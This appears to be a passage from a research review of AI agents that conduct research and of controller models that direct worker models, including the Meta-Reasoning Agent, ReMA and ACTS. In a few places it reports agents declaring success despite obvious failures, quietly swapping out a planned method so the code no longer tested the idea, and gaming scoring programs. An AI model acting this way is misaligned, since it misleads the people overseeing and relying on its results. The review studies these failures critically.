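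The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and on each of these the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a direct comparison. The researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which benefits from luck. A researcher with the same 150 attempts might have done much better.

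The more useful test was to give the agents the human ideas. In 30 new runs, the agents first had to implement one researcher's idea faithfully and could then improve it or abandon it for something better. Another 30 runs on the same seven behaviours had no assigned idea. The two groups reached similar scores. Giving five parallel agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

This is a fairer comparison than the one in DiscoveryAgent, because it includes many runs that differed only in the seed. It can still miss small effects, since the 30 pairs were spread unevenly over the seven behaviours, with seven pairs for one behaviour and a single pair for another. The seeds may also have been weak, since on three of the seven behaviours no human idea scored above zero while passing the test of general abilities. Both groups also read the same survey of published methods, so we can't tell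 from this comparison whether agents benefit from human ideas in general.

The agents' freedom to abandon an idea probably matters too. It limits the harm from a bad seed to a few attempts, but it also lets agents drift back to what they would have done anyway. In the earlier weak-to-strong experiment, different starting points helped because agents otherwise converged on approaches that made little progress. Here, the approach they converged on seems to have been good enough. On flattery, for instance, 98% of the proposed methods used the same basic training technique, and scores kept rising while the variety of ideas declined slightly. Seeds may therefore help mainly on problems where the approach a model uses by default fails. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in the model and the problem.

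Chen and colleagues paid researchers $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours of work. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model calls, or $192 for a full 48-hour run. Leaving aside GPU time, one human idea could therefore cost as much as six more unguided runs by a single agent.

To get more unusual methods, Chen and colleagues also had a language model reject any proposal it didn't judge novel enough. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 for flattery and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking, well above the human ideas at 36 and 41. Their benchmark scores were at least as good as without this filter. In a separate test with simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on flattery. These results only hint that an automated guide can increase novelty without reducing effectiveness, because there was just one run for each behaviour and a language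 model assigned the novelty scores.

### What unguided agents lacked

All these agents had a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions with no such score. They took the questions from two unpublished papers and had authors of those papers review the agents' work as they would a conference submission. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from those a model for tabular data was designed to handle. The paper behind the second question is called TabPFN below, after a model for tabular data.

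The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls and access to GPUs and the web. The researchers who wrote the questions gave no hint of which approaches were promising. The agents searched the literature, fixed computing problems and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, except that Kirgis and colleagues had to fix one bug in the surrounding software. Both papers were still clear rejections.

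| Reviewer's score | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

The reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and to conclusions that went beyond the evidence, and originality was not the weakest point of either paper. In the Personas paper, the agent had picked its main examples by hand. In the TabPFN paper, it tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could, which the reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow, although Kirgis and colleagues had asked the agents for a more readable version.

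Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The problems began when those hypotheses failed in small experiments. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction after that, although it had about 110 hours left. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

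The agents did receive criticism. They could send drafts to a reviewer agent and to outside AI reviewing tools, which raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. The reviewer agent never accepted a draft in about 15 rounds of revision. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and didn't start again with a better experiment. This is the gap between monitoring and control described at the start of the report. The serious objections also appeared in long lists alongside minor ones, so a guide might have helped simply by saying which objection was fatal. (Both papers were poor, so it is unclear whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.)

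Kirgis and colleagues had also expected the agents to stop exploring too soon, so they told them not to start writing for 48 hours unless another agent judged that they had explored enough. This made little difference. An agent that has run out of ideas can satisfy a time rule with minor variations, because the rule gives it nothing new to try. DiscoveryAgent has a person steer the agent just after a hypothesis has failed, which is where these agents went wrong. There was no guided run to test whether that would have saved the two papers.

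A repeat of the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for its most promising approach. It did find a dataset with real data changes, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, report four earlier attempts, using models from 2025. Six agents handled the stages from idea to outline, and the coding tool Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the papers. Three attempts failed. The fourth led to a paper, accepted at a conference that required AI systems as first authors, about why one method of detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training doesn't work. Trehan and Chopra list six recurring problems:

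- falling back on familiar tools and datasets from the training data
- drifting from the original plan when it became hard to carry out
- losing track of earlier decisions
- declaring success despite obvious failures
- knowing too little about the field
- designing poor experiments

The drift is particularly damaging for unexpected ideas. One attempt was meant to combine two recent methods to teach a model to plan ahead. When training hit time limits with only 1% of the steps complete, the agent replaced the planning method with a simpler, standard one. The code could then run, but it no longer tested the idea. An agent that hits such limits may often drop the unusual part of a plan first, since that part is the hardest to build and the least familiar from its own training. Even a supervisor who doesn't know the answer could catch this by comparing the code with the plan.

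People had more influence on these four attempts than the word "autonomous" suggests. Trehan and Chopra chose the ideas after asking the researchers who wrote the underlying papers how good and feasible the ideas were. They usually ended failing experiments themselves, although the system had an agent for deciding what to do next, and they edited the final paper to tone down its claims. Because they intervened this much, we can't tell from one success in four how often the agents would succeed alone.

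### Separating guidance from expertise and computation

When a guided run does better, the guide's knowledge may explain more of the improvement than the steering does. The scientist in the protein task might have achieved the same result by writing one sentence at the start: "learn the effects of mutations directly from the measurements." Researchers could test this by adding a group of autonomous runs that receive the expert's advice in writing before they begin. If these do as well as the steered runs, the expert's repeated choices between rounds added nothing beyond the knowledge in that advice. In another group, someone without expertise could choose between the agent's proposals, to show what steering contributes without specialist knowledge.

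Human judges create a different problem, because they usually know which work they are judging. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers may have been too harsh because they knew the papers came from AI and had already answered the same questions in their own way. The scientists who steered DiscoveryAgent and the participants in the user studies judged results they had helped to produce. Kirgis and colleagues also class as non-blind the ratings that volunteer PhD researchers gave to the output of Agent Laboratory, a 2025 system by Schmidgall and colleagues that links agents for literature review, experiments and report writing and lets people give feedback between stages. Blind review or a scoring program would remove this bias, but agents can game a scoring program, as the weak-to-strong agents showed.

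The remaining problem is how many runs a fair test needs. Suppose both modes of DiscoveryAgent used the same models and limits, and scores varied between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. (This figure is only an illustration, because Queen and colleagues don't report the variation.) Detecting a true difference of 0.02 would take 16 × (0.02/0.02)² = 16 runs in each mode, by the rule of thumb used above for user studies. The scientist could intervene in ten rounds of the steered protein run, so an expert would have to make about 160 decisions across 16 such runs, each after a round of experiments had finished. An agent that makes the decisions instead could repeat the test as often as the budget allows.

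## A controlling agent tested at equal budget

If an agent takes over the decisions that a scientist makes between rounds, researchers can repeat the comparison on hundreds of problems. Dahal and colleagues, a team at Meta, did this in September 2026. In their Meta-Reasoning Agent, a controller makes all the decisions about the run, and workers do the task. They compared it with a Direct Control Agent, which has the same model, workers and limit on model calls but chooses each action in a single step. Neither controller had extra training for the role, unlike systems in which developers train one model to direct another.

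### The four stages of a control cycle

The Meta-Reasoning Agent stores every worker's output as an artifact with an identifier and a title. An artifact can be an attempted proof, a critique or a note that the controller wrote for itself. The controller sees an index of titles and has to request the full text of older artifacts. It carries only a compact state from one cycle to the next, which records what the run has established and what is still open.

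Each cycle has four stages, and each stage starts with a fresh context and its own instructions.

| Stage | What the controller receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | the previous state and the full text of new worker outputs | an updated state |
| Propose | the updated state | a list of possible next steps |
| Evaluate | the state, the list and the budget | a rating of each step and a decision on what to run, with how many workers |
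| Dispatch | the decision | an instruction and a set of artifacts for each worker, or the final answer |

On proofs and puzzles, Assess also judges each new candidate as likely correct, incomplete because it has gaps, or fundamentally flawed. On programming tasks, it sorts the program's features into implemented, broken, unverified and unexplored, and keeps a list of dead ends. Every entry must cite a worker's report or a saved version of the code, so the controller can't simply accept a worker's claim that something works.

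Only Evaluate receives the budget, so that Propose doesn't leave out options that would use many calls. With 12 calls left, for instance, Propose can still list an approach that needs ten workers, and Evaluate can then try it with fewer.

Workers see the task, their instruction and the artifacts chosen for them, but never the controller's state or deliberation. Dahal and colleagues don't explain this choice. It probably makes checks more independent, since a worker that hasn't been told the controller already accepts a lemma has less reason to agree. But the instruction then has to contain everything the worker needs. According to the Dispatch prompt for programming tasks, passing on a label from the deliberation without explaining it is the stage's "single biggest failure mode", because workers then guess what it means.

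### One proof from first attempt to submission

As an illustration, suppose an olympiad-style problem has an allowance of 100 calls. The four stages use at least one call each, so a first cycle with three workers could use 7 calls, leaving 93. In general, if a cycle starts with b calls and uses c for control and w for workers, the next one starts with b − c − w.

The workers return an induction proof that depends on an unverified lemma, and two failed attempts. In the second cycle, Assess marks the induction proof as having gaps and records in the state that everything depends on the lemma. Propose lists four options: prove the lemma, look for a counterexample, find an induction that avoids the lemma, or start again. With 91 calls left, Evaluate assigns two workers to prove the lemma and one to look for a counterexample, since either result would settle the open question. Dispatch gives all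 three the induction proof and the exact statement to examine. After this cycle, 86 calls remain.

Suppose one worker proves the lemma and the search for a counterexample finds nothing. The controller can't join the two pieces itself, because it can only submit an artifact that is already in memory. A third cycle therefore sends both pieces to a worker, which writes the complete proof. A fourth has another worker check it, and a fifth submits it. These three cycles use 5, 5 and 4 calls, so the whole run uses 28 of the 100. If a worker had found a counterexample, Assess would have recorded the lemma as a dead end, and the next cycle could have tried an induction that avoids it.

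The system records which artifacts each worker received, so researchers can trace how the final proof came about. In this example, the complete proof is linked to the original induction and the proof of the lemma, while independent attempts have no such links.

### The matched agent and the benchmarks

The Direct Control Agent works in one long conversation. It reads everything that has happened so far, then launches workers or submits an answer. It can also choose which earlier outputs each worker sees, so it could build a proof from parts in the same way.

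Dahal and colleagues ran both agents with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Problems | Call allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO ProofBench-Advanced | write olympiad-style proofs, each worth up to 7 points | 30 | 25, 50, 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid | 120 | 25, 50, 100 |
| LongCoT-mini | solve problems with many dependent steps, in fields from chemistry to chess | 507 | 25, 50, 100 |
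| ProgramBench | rebuild a program without seeing its code | 200 | 400, 800, 1,200 |

On the first three, a worker is a single model call without tools. On ProgramBench, it is a coding agent that can make many calls, and both its calls and the controller's count towards the allowance. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) built the hidden tests in *ProgramBench* by having agents try many inputs on the original programs.

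At the largest allowances, the scores in per cent were as follows, with direct control first and meta-reasoning second.

| Model | IMO ProofBench-Advanced | ARC-AGI-2 | LongCoT-mini | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 → 91.3 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 53.5 → 62.7 | 46.9 → 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 63.7 → 71.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.0 → 80.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 | 65.3 → 66.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |
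| Mean gain | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The Meta-Reasoning Agent scored higher in all 12 comparisons. If the two agents were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the probability of this result would be about 1 in 4,000, but the comparisons share models and problems.

Several of the individual gains are tiny. GPT-5.5's 0.4-point gain on LongCoT-mini, for example, amounts to two problems out of 507. Much of each mean gain also comes from one model, Gemini on the three reasoning benchmarks and GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench. Without that model, the mean gains fall to between about 1 and 3 points. If we treat the two agents' results as independent samples, Gemini's 9.2-point gain on LongCoT-mini is about three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance, but its 6.7-point gain on ARC-AGI-2 is only about 1.3.

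On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, meta-reasoning reached 71.5%, compared with 58.0% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Direct control reached 63.7%, so the four stages can't account for 5.7 of the 13.5 points. Codex also ran without its native tools and without a tool that let both controllers inspect earlier versions of the code. With Opus 4.8, meta-reasoning's lead over Anthropic's Claude Code was much smaller (67.2% against 65.5%).

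### Equal allowances, unequal use

Both agents had the same call limit and could stop early, which direct control often did. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, it used about 18% of its 1,200 calls, or roughly 216. The Meta-Reasoning Agent used between 89 and 101% at this setting, depending on the model. It can slightly exceed the limit because workers already running may finish. The gain of 7.8 points therefore took about five times as many calls.

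The prompts may explain part of this difference. On the reasoning benchmarks, Assess is instructed to "Default to CONTINUE", and Evaluate to treat further refinement as generally safer than stopping too soon. On ProgramBench, Evaluate is instructed to continue if another worker would add "more than nothing". The Direct Control Agent's prompt has no such encouragement, and the agent could finish as soon as it considered the program ready.

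*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with early stopping on ProgramBench. Lead agents that kept working while their workers ran often ended the task before every worker had reported, and scored about 6 points lower than leads that waited. More detailed instructions, including one to collect every report before finishing, closed the gap. The Direct Control Agent might also have done better with a few more sentences in its prompt.

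However, more calls alone don't always improve the score much. With Opus 4.8, direct control used 376 calls when allowed 400 and 768 when allowed 1,200, but its score rose only from 62.7 to 65.3%, and was highest at the middle allowance. With GPT-5.5, meta-reasoning's score rose from 64.1 to 71.5% over the same range of allowances, while direct control stayed near 64%.

Dahal and colleagues did not include a best-of-n baseline. The budget for one long meta-reasoning run with GPT-5.5 would cover about five direct-control runs of 216 calls each. An agent couldn't use the hidden tests to choose the best one to submit, but it could compare each finished program with the original on its own inputs.

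*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reviewed nine studies of systems in which several agents communicate. The system beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could also draw several samples. In data from Choi and colleagues, for example, average accuracy was 67.0% for one answer, 71.5% for a debate among five agents, and 74.7% for a simple vote among five independent answers.

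Voting doesn't work for proofs or whole programs, because no two are identical. For such work, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a baseline of independent attempts followed by one call that reads them all and selects or combines them. He also argues that a system can claim improvement over a baseline only if the baseline uses at least as many resources. By that standard, a direct-control run that stops after 216 calls is too weak a baseline.

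Even if both agents had used the same number of calls, they could have processed very different amounts of text. On the longest Opus 4.8 proof runs, the Direct Control Agent's history passed one million characters, while the other controller's compact state stayed in the thousands or tens of thousands. Each direct-control decision could therefore require more computation than one stage of meta-reasoning, so counting calls may favour either agent. For this reason, Dahal and colleagues make no claims about efficiency in tokens (the word fragments that models process) or in time. The choice of unit can matter a great deal. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents did better than multi-agent systems when both had the same budget of thinking tokens.

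### Finding, recognising and submitting a correct answer

Dahal and colleagues graded the intermediate answers on the three reasoning benchmarks, which let them measure coverage and selection separately. Coverage improved in most settings. With Gemini, it rose by 20 percentage points on the proofs (six of the 30 problems) and by 10 points on LongCoT-mini. With Opus 4.8 on LongCoT-mini, the two agents had about the same coverage.

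Some of this improvement may come from making more attempts, since on the proofs with Gemini the Meta-Reasoning Agent produced about twice as many worker outputs as direct control. But the links between outputs increased about tenfold, so it was also building much more on earlier work, which repeated sampling can't do.

To submit a correct answer, the agent also has to recognise it. Each worker rated its confidence in its answer as high, medium or low, and the controller's verdicts provided a second rating. Each rating's score is the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer is rated higher, with ties counting as half, so chance is 0.5. For example, if three correct proofs are rated high, high and medium, and two wrong ones are rated high and medium, then two of the six pairs are in the right order, three are ties and one is in the wrong order, which gives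 (2 + 1.5)/6 ≈ 0.58.

For Gemini on the proofs, the workers scored 0.55 on this measure and the controller scored 0.88, which is the gap described earlier. The controller had the advantage of seeing the worker's own rating along with the proof. The gap was similarly large for Gemini on ARC-AGI-2 and almost absent for GPT-5.5 on LongCoT-mini. The Direct Control Agent doesn't record verdicts, so we don't know whether it judges answers less well.

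The gains in selection were less even. Agents usually submit one of the outputs at the end of the longest chain of dependent work, and about three-quarters of the runs on ARC-AGI-2 and LongCoT-mini had several such outputs. Dahal and colleagues therefore compared the submitted answer with a random choice among them, using only runs that contained a correct answer. If one of three candidates is correct, a random choice succeeds a third of the time, so an agent scores 0.67 above chance for submitting the correct one and 0.33 below chance for submitting a wrong one.

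On ARC-AGI-2 with GPT-5.5, meta-reasoning gained an average of 11 percentage points and direct control gained 3. Meta-reasoning was also ahead on ARC-AGI-2 with Opus 4.8 and on LongCoT-mini with GPT-5.5. On LongCoT-mini, the two agents were about equal with Opus 4.8, and direct control was slightly ahead with Gemini. Gemini's large improvement on that benchmark therefore seems to have come from finding more correct answers rather than choosing better among the final candidates.

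### When more checking does harm

On the chess problems in LongCoT-mini, meta-reasoning did worse than direct control. Dahal and colleagues looked at a sample of these runs and suspect that further checking led the agent to abandon correct answers. They haven't fully analysed the failure, but the instructions to continue when in doubt could well contribute to it.

A simple model from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows how this can happen. He developed it for agents that debate, but it applies equally to repeated checking. Suppose each round corrects a wrong answer with probability a and spoils a right one with probability s. If a share p of answers is right before the round, the expected change is

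(1 − p)a − ps,

which is negative when p is greater than a/(a + s). With a = 0.2 and s = 0.1, the threshold is two-thirds. A round raises an accuracy of 50% to 55%, but lowers one of 80% to 76%. The same checking routine can thus help on hard problems and do harm on easy ones.

A controller with good judgement can still waste resources. In *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, Vats (2026) tested a small decision model called Jev as the controller of an agent that works in the command line. At set points, such as when the agent asked to finish, Jev could let it proceed or send it short advice, such as to verify its work. The experiment covered 21 tasks with three attempts each. It included a placebo controller that intervened at the same points but chose its responses at random, with frequencies taken from Jev's earlier choices.

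Jev distinguished successful from unsuccessful finish requests fairly well, scoring 0.78 where chance is 0.5. It raised the cost per attempt by 19%, but the agent passed 73.0% of attempts with or without it. With the placebo, the cost barely changed and the agent passed 71.4% of attempts. The study used too few tasks to rule out a moderate effect on the pass rate, but the increase in cost is clearer.

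Jev underestimated how often finish requests were justified. It gave them an average probability of 0.50, when 87% were justified. Even among the runs it rated lowest, 79% passed, so most of its requests for verification went to correct work. It also never used its option to abandon a run, although hopeless runs continued until they reached a limit. The checks had little value as computations because they could seldom change the outcome enough to justify the resources they used. Jev is much simpler than the Meta-Reasoning Agent's controller, but a score of 0.88 for judging proofs doesn't guarantee that the controller's decisions are useful either. A placebo that sometimes picked at random from the Propose list would show how much the controller's choices contribute.

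### The cost of control at small budgets

The Meta-Reasoning Agent did not beat direct control at every budget. With Opus 4.8 and 400 calls on ProgramBench, it scored 56.6%, compared with 62.7% for direct control. With GPT-5.5, it was also slightly behind at 400 calls. Dahal and colleagues consider this consistent with the extra stages using up budget before their benefits appear.

The overhead of meta-reasoning is easiest to see on the reasoning benchmarks, where each worker uses only one call. Suppose a controller has 25 calls and launches three workers at a time. Meta-reasoning needs at least 7 calls per cycle and another 4 to stop, so it can complete at most three cycles, or nine attempts. Direct control needs one call to launch the workers and three for their work, so it can complete six rounds, or 18 attempts, with one call left to submit. If every attempt were independent and had a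 10% chance of success, coverage would be 61% with nine attempts and 85% with 18, a gap that meta-reasoning would have to close by making better decisions.

This arithmetic doesn't fully explain the loss on ProgramBench, where a coding worker may use dozens of calls and four more for control add little. But a stage can take several calls if the controller stops to read or write notes. On two of the reasoning benchmarks, Opus 4.8 wrote many notes that it never read again. If it did the same on ProgramBench, control could use well over four calls per cycle. Dahal and colleagues don't report how much each cause contributed to the loss, so other causes are possible, such as running out of calls with the program only partly built.

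### Which part of the design helps

The Meta-Reasoning Agent differs from the Direct Control Agent in at least three ways. It works in stages, keeps a compact state, and reads and writes stored notes. Dahal and colleagues changed all of these together, so their results don't show which one produced the gains. The agents also finish differently, since the Direct Control Agent can write its own final answer. Ablations could separate these effects, for instance by giving the Direct Control Agent a compact state but no stages.

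The compact state may help because models have trouble finding relevant information in very long histories. *OrchBench* (2026) supports this in simulation. When an agent could hold only 16,000 tokens in context, spreading the work across several agents improved its quality score by 0.302. At 128,000 tokens, the average advantage was only 0.007, and it came from the longest problems, on which a single agent still had to compress its history many times. This suggests that the compact state should matter most on runs long enough to overload direct control. The compact state can also lose information that later becomes important, unless the controller looks it up.

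In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026), a manager agent directing a worker through structured phases reached 62%, compared with 53% when the two worked in a simple loop. This suggests that organised exploration and planning help beyond just having a supervisor.

On ProgramBench, much of the benefit may come from collecting information about the original program. Samway and colleagues found that teams beat single agents but cost three to seven times as much. A lead agent that used workers only for planning and exploration scored as well as one that used them throughout, at half the cost. Cheap models also worked well as planners when a strong model led the team, but they lowered the score as programmers. Planners try out the original program's options and report what they find, so they can supply facts that the lead doesn't have. The Meta-Reasoning Agent's list of unexplored features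 may help in the same way, by directing workers to those features.

Results also depend on which model is the controller. *LoopArena* (2026) compares different models as controllers of the same coding worker. The best controller beat a fixed control routine, but the highest strict success rate on complete tasks was only 36.25%.

### Correct answers and unexpected ideas

All four benchmarks in the comparison by Dahal and colleagues have a clear standard of success, so they test whether control makes reasoning more effective, but none rewards originality. A clever proof scores no higher than a routine one, and a rebuilt program only has to behave like the original. The Evaluate prompt for ProgramBench even includes the line, "Ugly, hardcoded, or narrow implementations are fine as long as they pass." On the reasoning benchmarks, the controller considers variety, but only as the last of three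 criteria for choosing between equally valuable options.

Gemini's correct proofs of the six additional olympiad problems are the most likely place to find unexpected ideas. Mathematicians could compare them with a large sample of unguided attempts to see whether the proofs use techniques that the model rarely tries on its own. If a proof's technique is common in the sample, the controller mainly helped Gemini complete or repair a familiar approach.

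In open-ended research, a coding worker has no original program to compare its results with, and a controller that wrongly marks a new hypothesis as "fundamentally flawed" may never return to it.

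## Training one model to direct another model's reasoning

The controller that Dahal and colleagues tested followed a prompt and never learned from its results. Other teams have trained one model to direct another, mostly by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, each earns a reward, and training makes the choices behind the better attempts more likely. If the reward depends on the worker's answer, the controller can learn which instructions help that worker, even if no person could have written them down.

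### ReMA: a planner and a solver that learn together

Wan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReMA*, trained two copies of a model for different roles. A high-level agent reads the problem and writes a plan, for instance by splitting the problem into parts. A low-level agent reads the problem and the plan and writes the solution. If x is the problem, m the plan and y the solution, the probability of a given plan and solution is

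Pr(m, y given x) = Pr_high(m given x) × Pr_low(y given x and m).

The same formula describes a single model that plans before it solves, but that model uses one set of parameters for both factors. ReMA separates the two factors, so training can improve the planning without changing how the low-level agent solves problems.

The low-level agent gets a reward of 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format and −1 for a wrong answer not in that format. The high-level agent's reward is the fraction of solutions written from its plan that are right, so a plan that leads to three right solutions out of four gets 0.75. The high-level agent loses a point if it states an answer itself. Without that penalty, it could solve the problem and pass on the answer instead of planning.

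The two agents take turns training, with one frozen while the other learns. Each phase uses only problems that the pair solves between 20 and 80% of the time, because problems that every plan solves, or that no plan solves, don't show which plans are better. Wan and colleagues argue that in an idealised version of this procedure no step lowers the expected reward, so training settles at a point where neither agent can improve alone. The result can still be poor. If the low-level agent has learned to ignore plans, better plans don't increase the reward, so the high-level agent doesn't learn to write them.

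Wan and colleagues trained ReMA on 7,500 competition problems and tested it on seven mathematics benchmarks. They compared it with the untrained model and with two kinds of single-agent training, one for solving directly and one for planning and solving in a single pass.

| Average accuracy (%) | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to plan and solve | ReMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.1 | 25.5 | 25.6 | 26.7 |
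| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9 | 33.3 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.2 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 53.1 |

ReMA has the best average with all three models, but its lead over single-agent training is only 1 to 2 points, and much of that comes from two small tests. AIME24 has 30 problems and AMC23 has 40, but each counts as much toward the average as benchmarks with hundreds. With Qwen, ReMA solved four more problems than the untrained model on each of these two tests, but the average on the other five benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 58.8%. Without the two small tests, ReMA beats both kinds of single-agent training only with Llama 3.1. ReMA also trained two copies of the model instead of one, and probably did more training in total, at least with Qwen.

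The results were even weaker on a second task, picking the better of two answers. With Llama 3.1, ReMA scored about a point higher than single-agent training (68.3% against 67.4%), but with Qwen it scored lower than both single-agent versions (70.2% against 71.2% and 72.4%). ReMA led with both models under a looser split of the data, in which the same instruction could appear in both training and test. The paper's largest advertised improvement on this task, 8.5 points, comes from the looser split.

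Model size also mattered. In one experiment, the high-level agent could decompose the problem, rewrite it or add nothing. An agent with 1 billion parameters soon added nothing to any problem, which was the easiest way to avoid penalties for bad formatting. An agent with 8 billion parameters learned to use more elaborate plans on harder problems.

In all these tests, the high-level agent wrote one plan and never saw the result. In a multi-turn version, the two agents alternate, so the high-level agent can monitor the work and revise the plan. Both agents in this version share the same parameters and differ only in their instructions. The model first had to learn the format from about 800 examples prepared with GPT-4o.

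If every token counts equally in training, a turn of 400 tokens has four times the influence of one with 100, which can encourage rambling. Wan and colleagues therefore averaged within each turn first, and limited how far one update could change a turn as a whole. On a small set of problems, this reached high rewards in fewer steps. In the full experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from about 55 to 70%, and the average on the seven benchmarks rose by about 5%. But the version of ReMA that most resembles guidance during a run is also the least reliable, because under some limits on the length and number of turns, the model collapsed into repeating itself or giving empty replies.

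### Steering a frozen reasoner

When both agents learn, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from better direction. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (Xia, Xie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training only the controller. The method, ACTS, leaves the reasoner's parameters frozen and intervenes in its chain of thought, the text it writes before answering.

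Xia and colleagues describe the task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action.

| Element | In ACTS |
|---|---|
| State | the question, every reasoning step and controller action so far, and the share of the token budget that remains |
| Action | one of seven strategies, and a short phrase that opens the reasoner's next step |
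| Transition | the reasoner continues from that phrase to the end of the step, and its tokens come off the budget |
| Reward | a single number at the end, based on the answer and the remaining budget |

The strategies are understand, plan, execute, explore, check, summarise and conclude. The controller might write "Wait, let me verify" to make the reasoner check its work, and the reasoner then continues as if it had written those words itself. A 400-token step uses 5% of an 8,000-token budget.

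Let b be the share of the budget left at the end, which is negative if the run overspent. The reward is

- 1 + 0.5 × min(b, 0) for a right answer
- −0.5 × |b| for a wrong answer.

A right answer that exceeds the budget by 40% earns 0.8. A wrong answer that leaves 60% of the budget unused earns −0.3, while one that uses the whole budget earns 0. Xia and colleagues allow a 10% margin before any penalty applies. The penalty for stopping early on a wrong answer discourages the controller from staying within budget by giving up on hard questions.

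The controller is a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. It first learned by imitation from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, in which another model had labelled the strategy behind each step and extracted the step's opening phrase. The controller was then trained by reinforcement learning with a 7-billion-parameter reasoner that had itself been trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

Xia and colleagues tested the controller on four mathematics benchmarks and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The table shows percentage accuracy without and with the controller, then the change in the number of tokens, including the controller's own.

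| Benchmark | DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 83.6 → 82.8 (−53%) | 92.6 → 85.2 (−57%) | 97.2 → 95.2 (−37%) |
| AIME24 | 28.0 → 36.7 (−38%) | 51.3 → 60.0 (−37%) | 76.0 → 73.3 (−25%) |
| AMC | 63.1 → 65.1 (−53%) | 83.1 → 79.8 (−43%) | 89.2 → 86.7 (−20%) |
| OlympiadBench | 42.5 → 45.9 (−64%) | 59.6 → 58.1 (−51%) | 67.7 → 66.5 (−27%) |
| GPQA Diamond | 18.2 → 30.1 (−59%) | 38.9 → 46.8 (−48%) | 58.8 → 58.6 (−32%) |

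The savings are large and consistent, but the effect on accuracy is mixed. The weaker reasoners improved most on hard questions, while Qwen3 lost a little on every benchmark and the 7B reasoner lost 7.4 points on MATH-500. GPQA questions have four options, so the smallest reasoner's unguided score of 18.2% is below the 25% expected from guessing. It probably often failed to reach a usable answer, and some of its gain may come from finishing more often.

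Where accuracy rose, the guided runs also used fewer tokens than the unguided ones, which makes the result stronger in that respect than the one for the prompted controller in the previous section. Fewer tokens don't always mean less computation, though. Xia and colleagues estimate that ACTS needed about 74% of the usual computation with the two larger reasoners and 99% with the smallest, which is smaller than its controller. The estimate counts only the text the models write, so it leaves out the computation the controller uses to read each step.

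With Qwen3, a simpler method called DEER did almost as well as ACTS. DEER stops the reasoner once the reasoner is confident in a trial answer. It was more accurate than ACTS on three of the five benchmarks but used more tokens on those three. None of the baselines used the saved tokens for several short unguided attempts and a vote.

Xia and colleagues also found that, with the 7B reasoner, 28% of the savings came from questions that the reasoner got wrong alone and right with the controller. In their example, the unguided reasoner found the right answer, made a mistake while checking it, and switched to a wrong one. The controller had it check the answer methodically and stop. Here the controller improved selection, in the sense used earlier, since the reasoner had already found the right answer without help.

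### Planners and coaches for other models

In *rSIM*, Chen, Li and Niu (2025) trained a planner that picks one of nine written strategies, such as decomposition, validation or self-reflection, before each step of another model's reasoning. The planner and the reasoner train together, with more weight on the planner at first and on the reasoner later. With a planner of the same size, Llama 3.2 1B's score on the MATH benchmark rose from 30.6% to 57.0%, but better direction explains only part of the gain because Llama was trained too.

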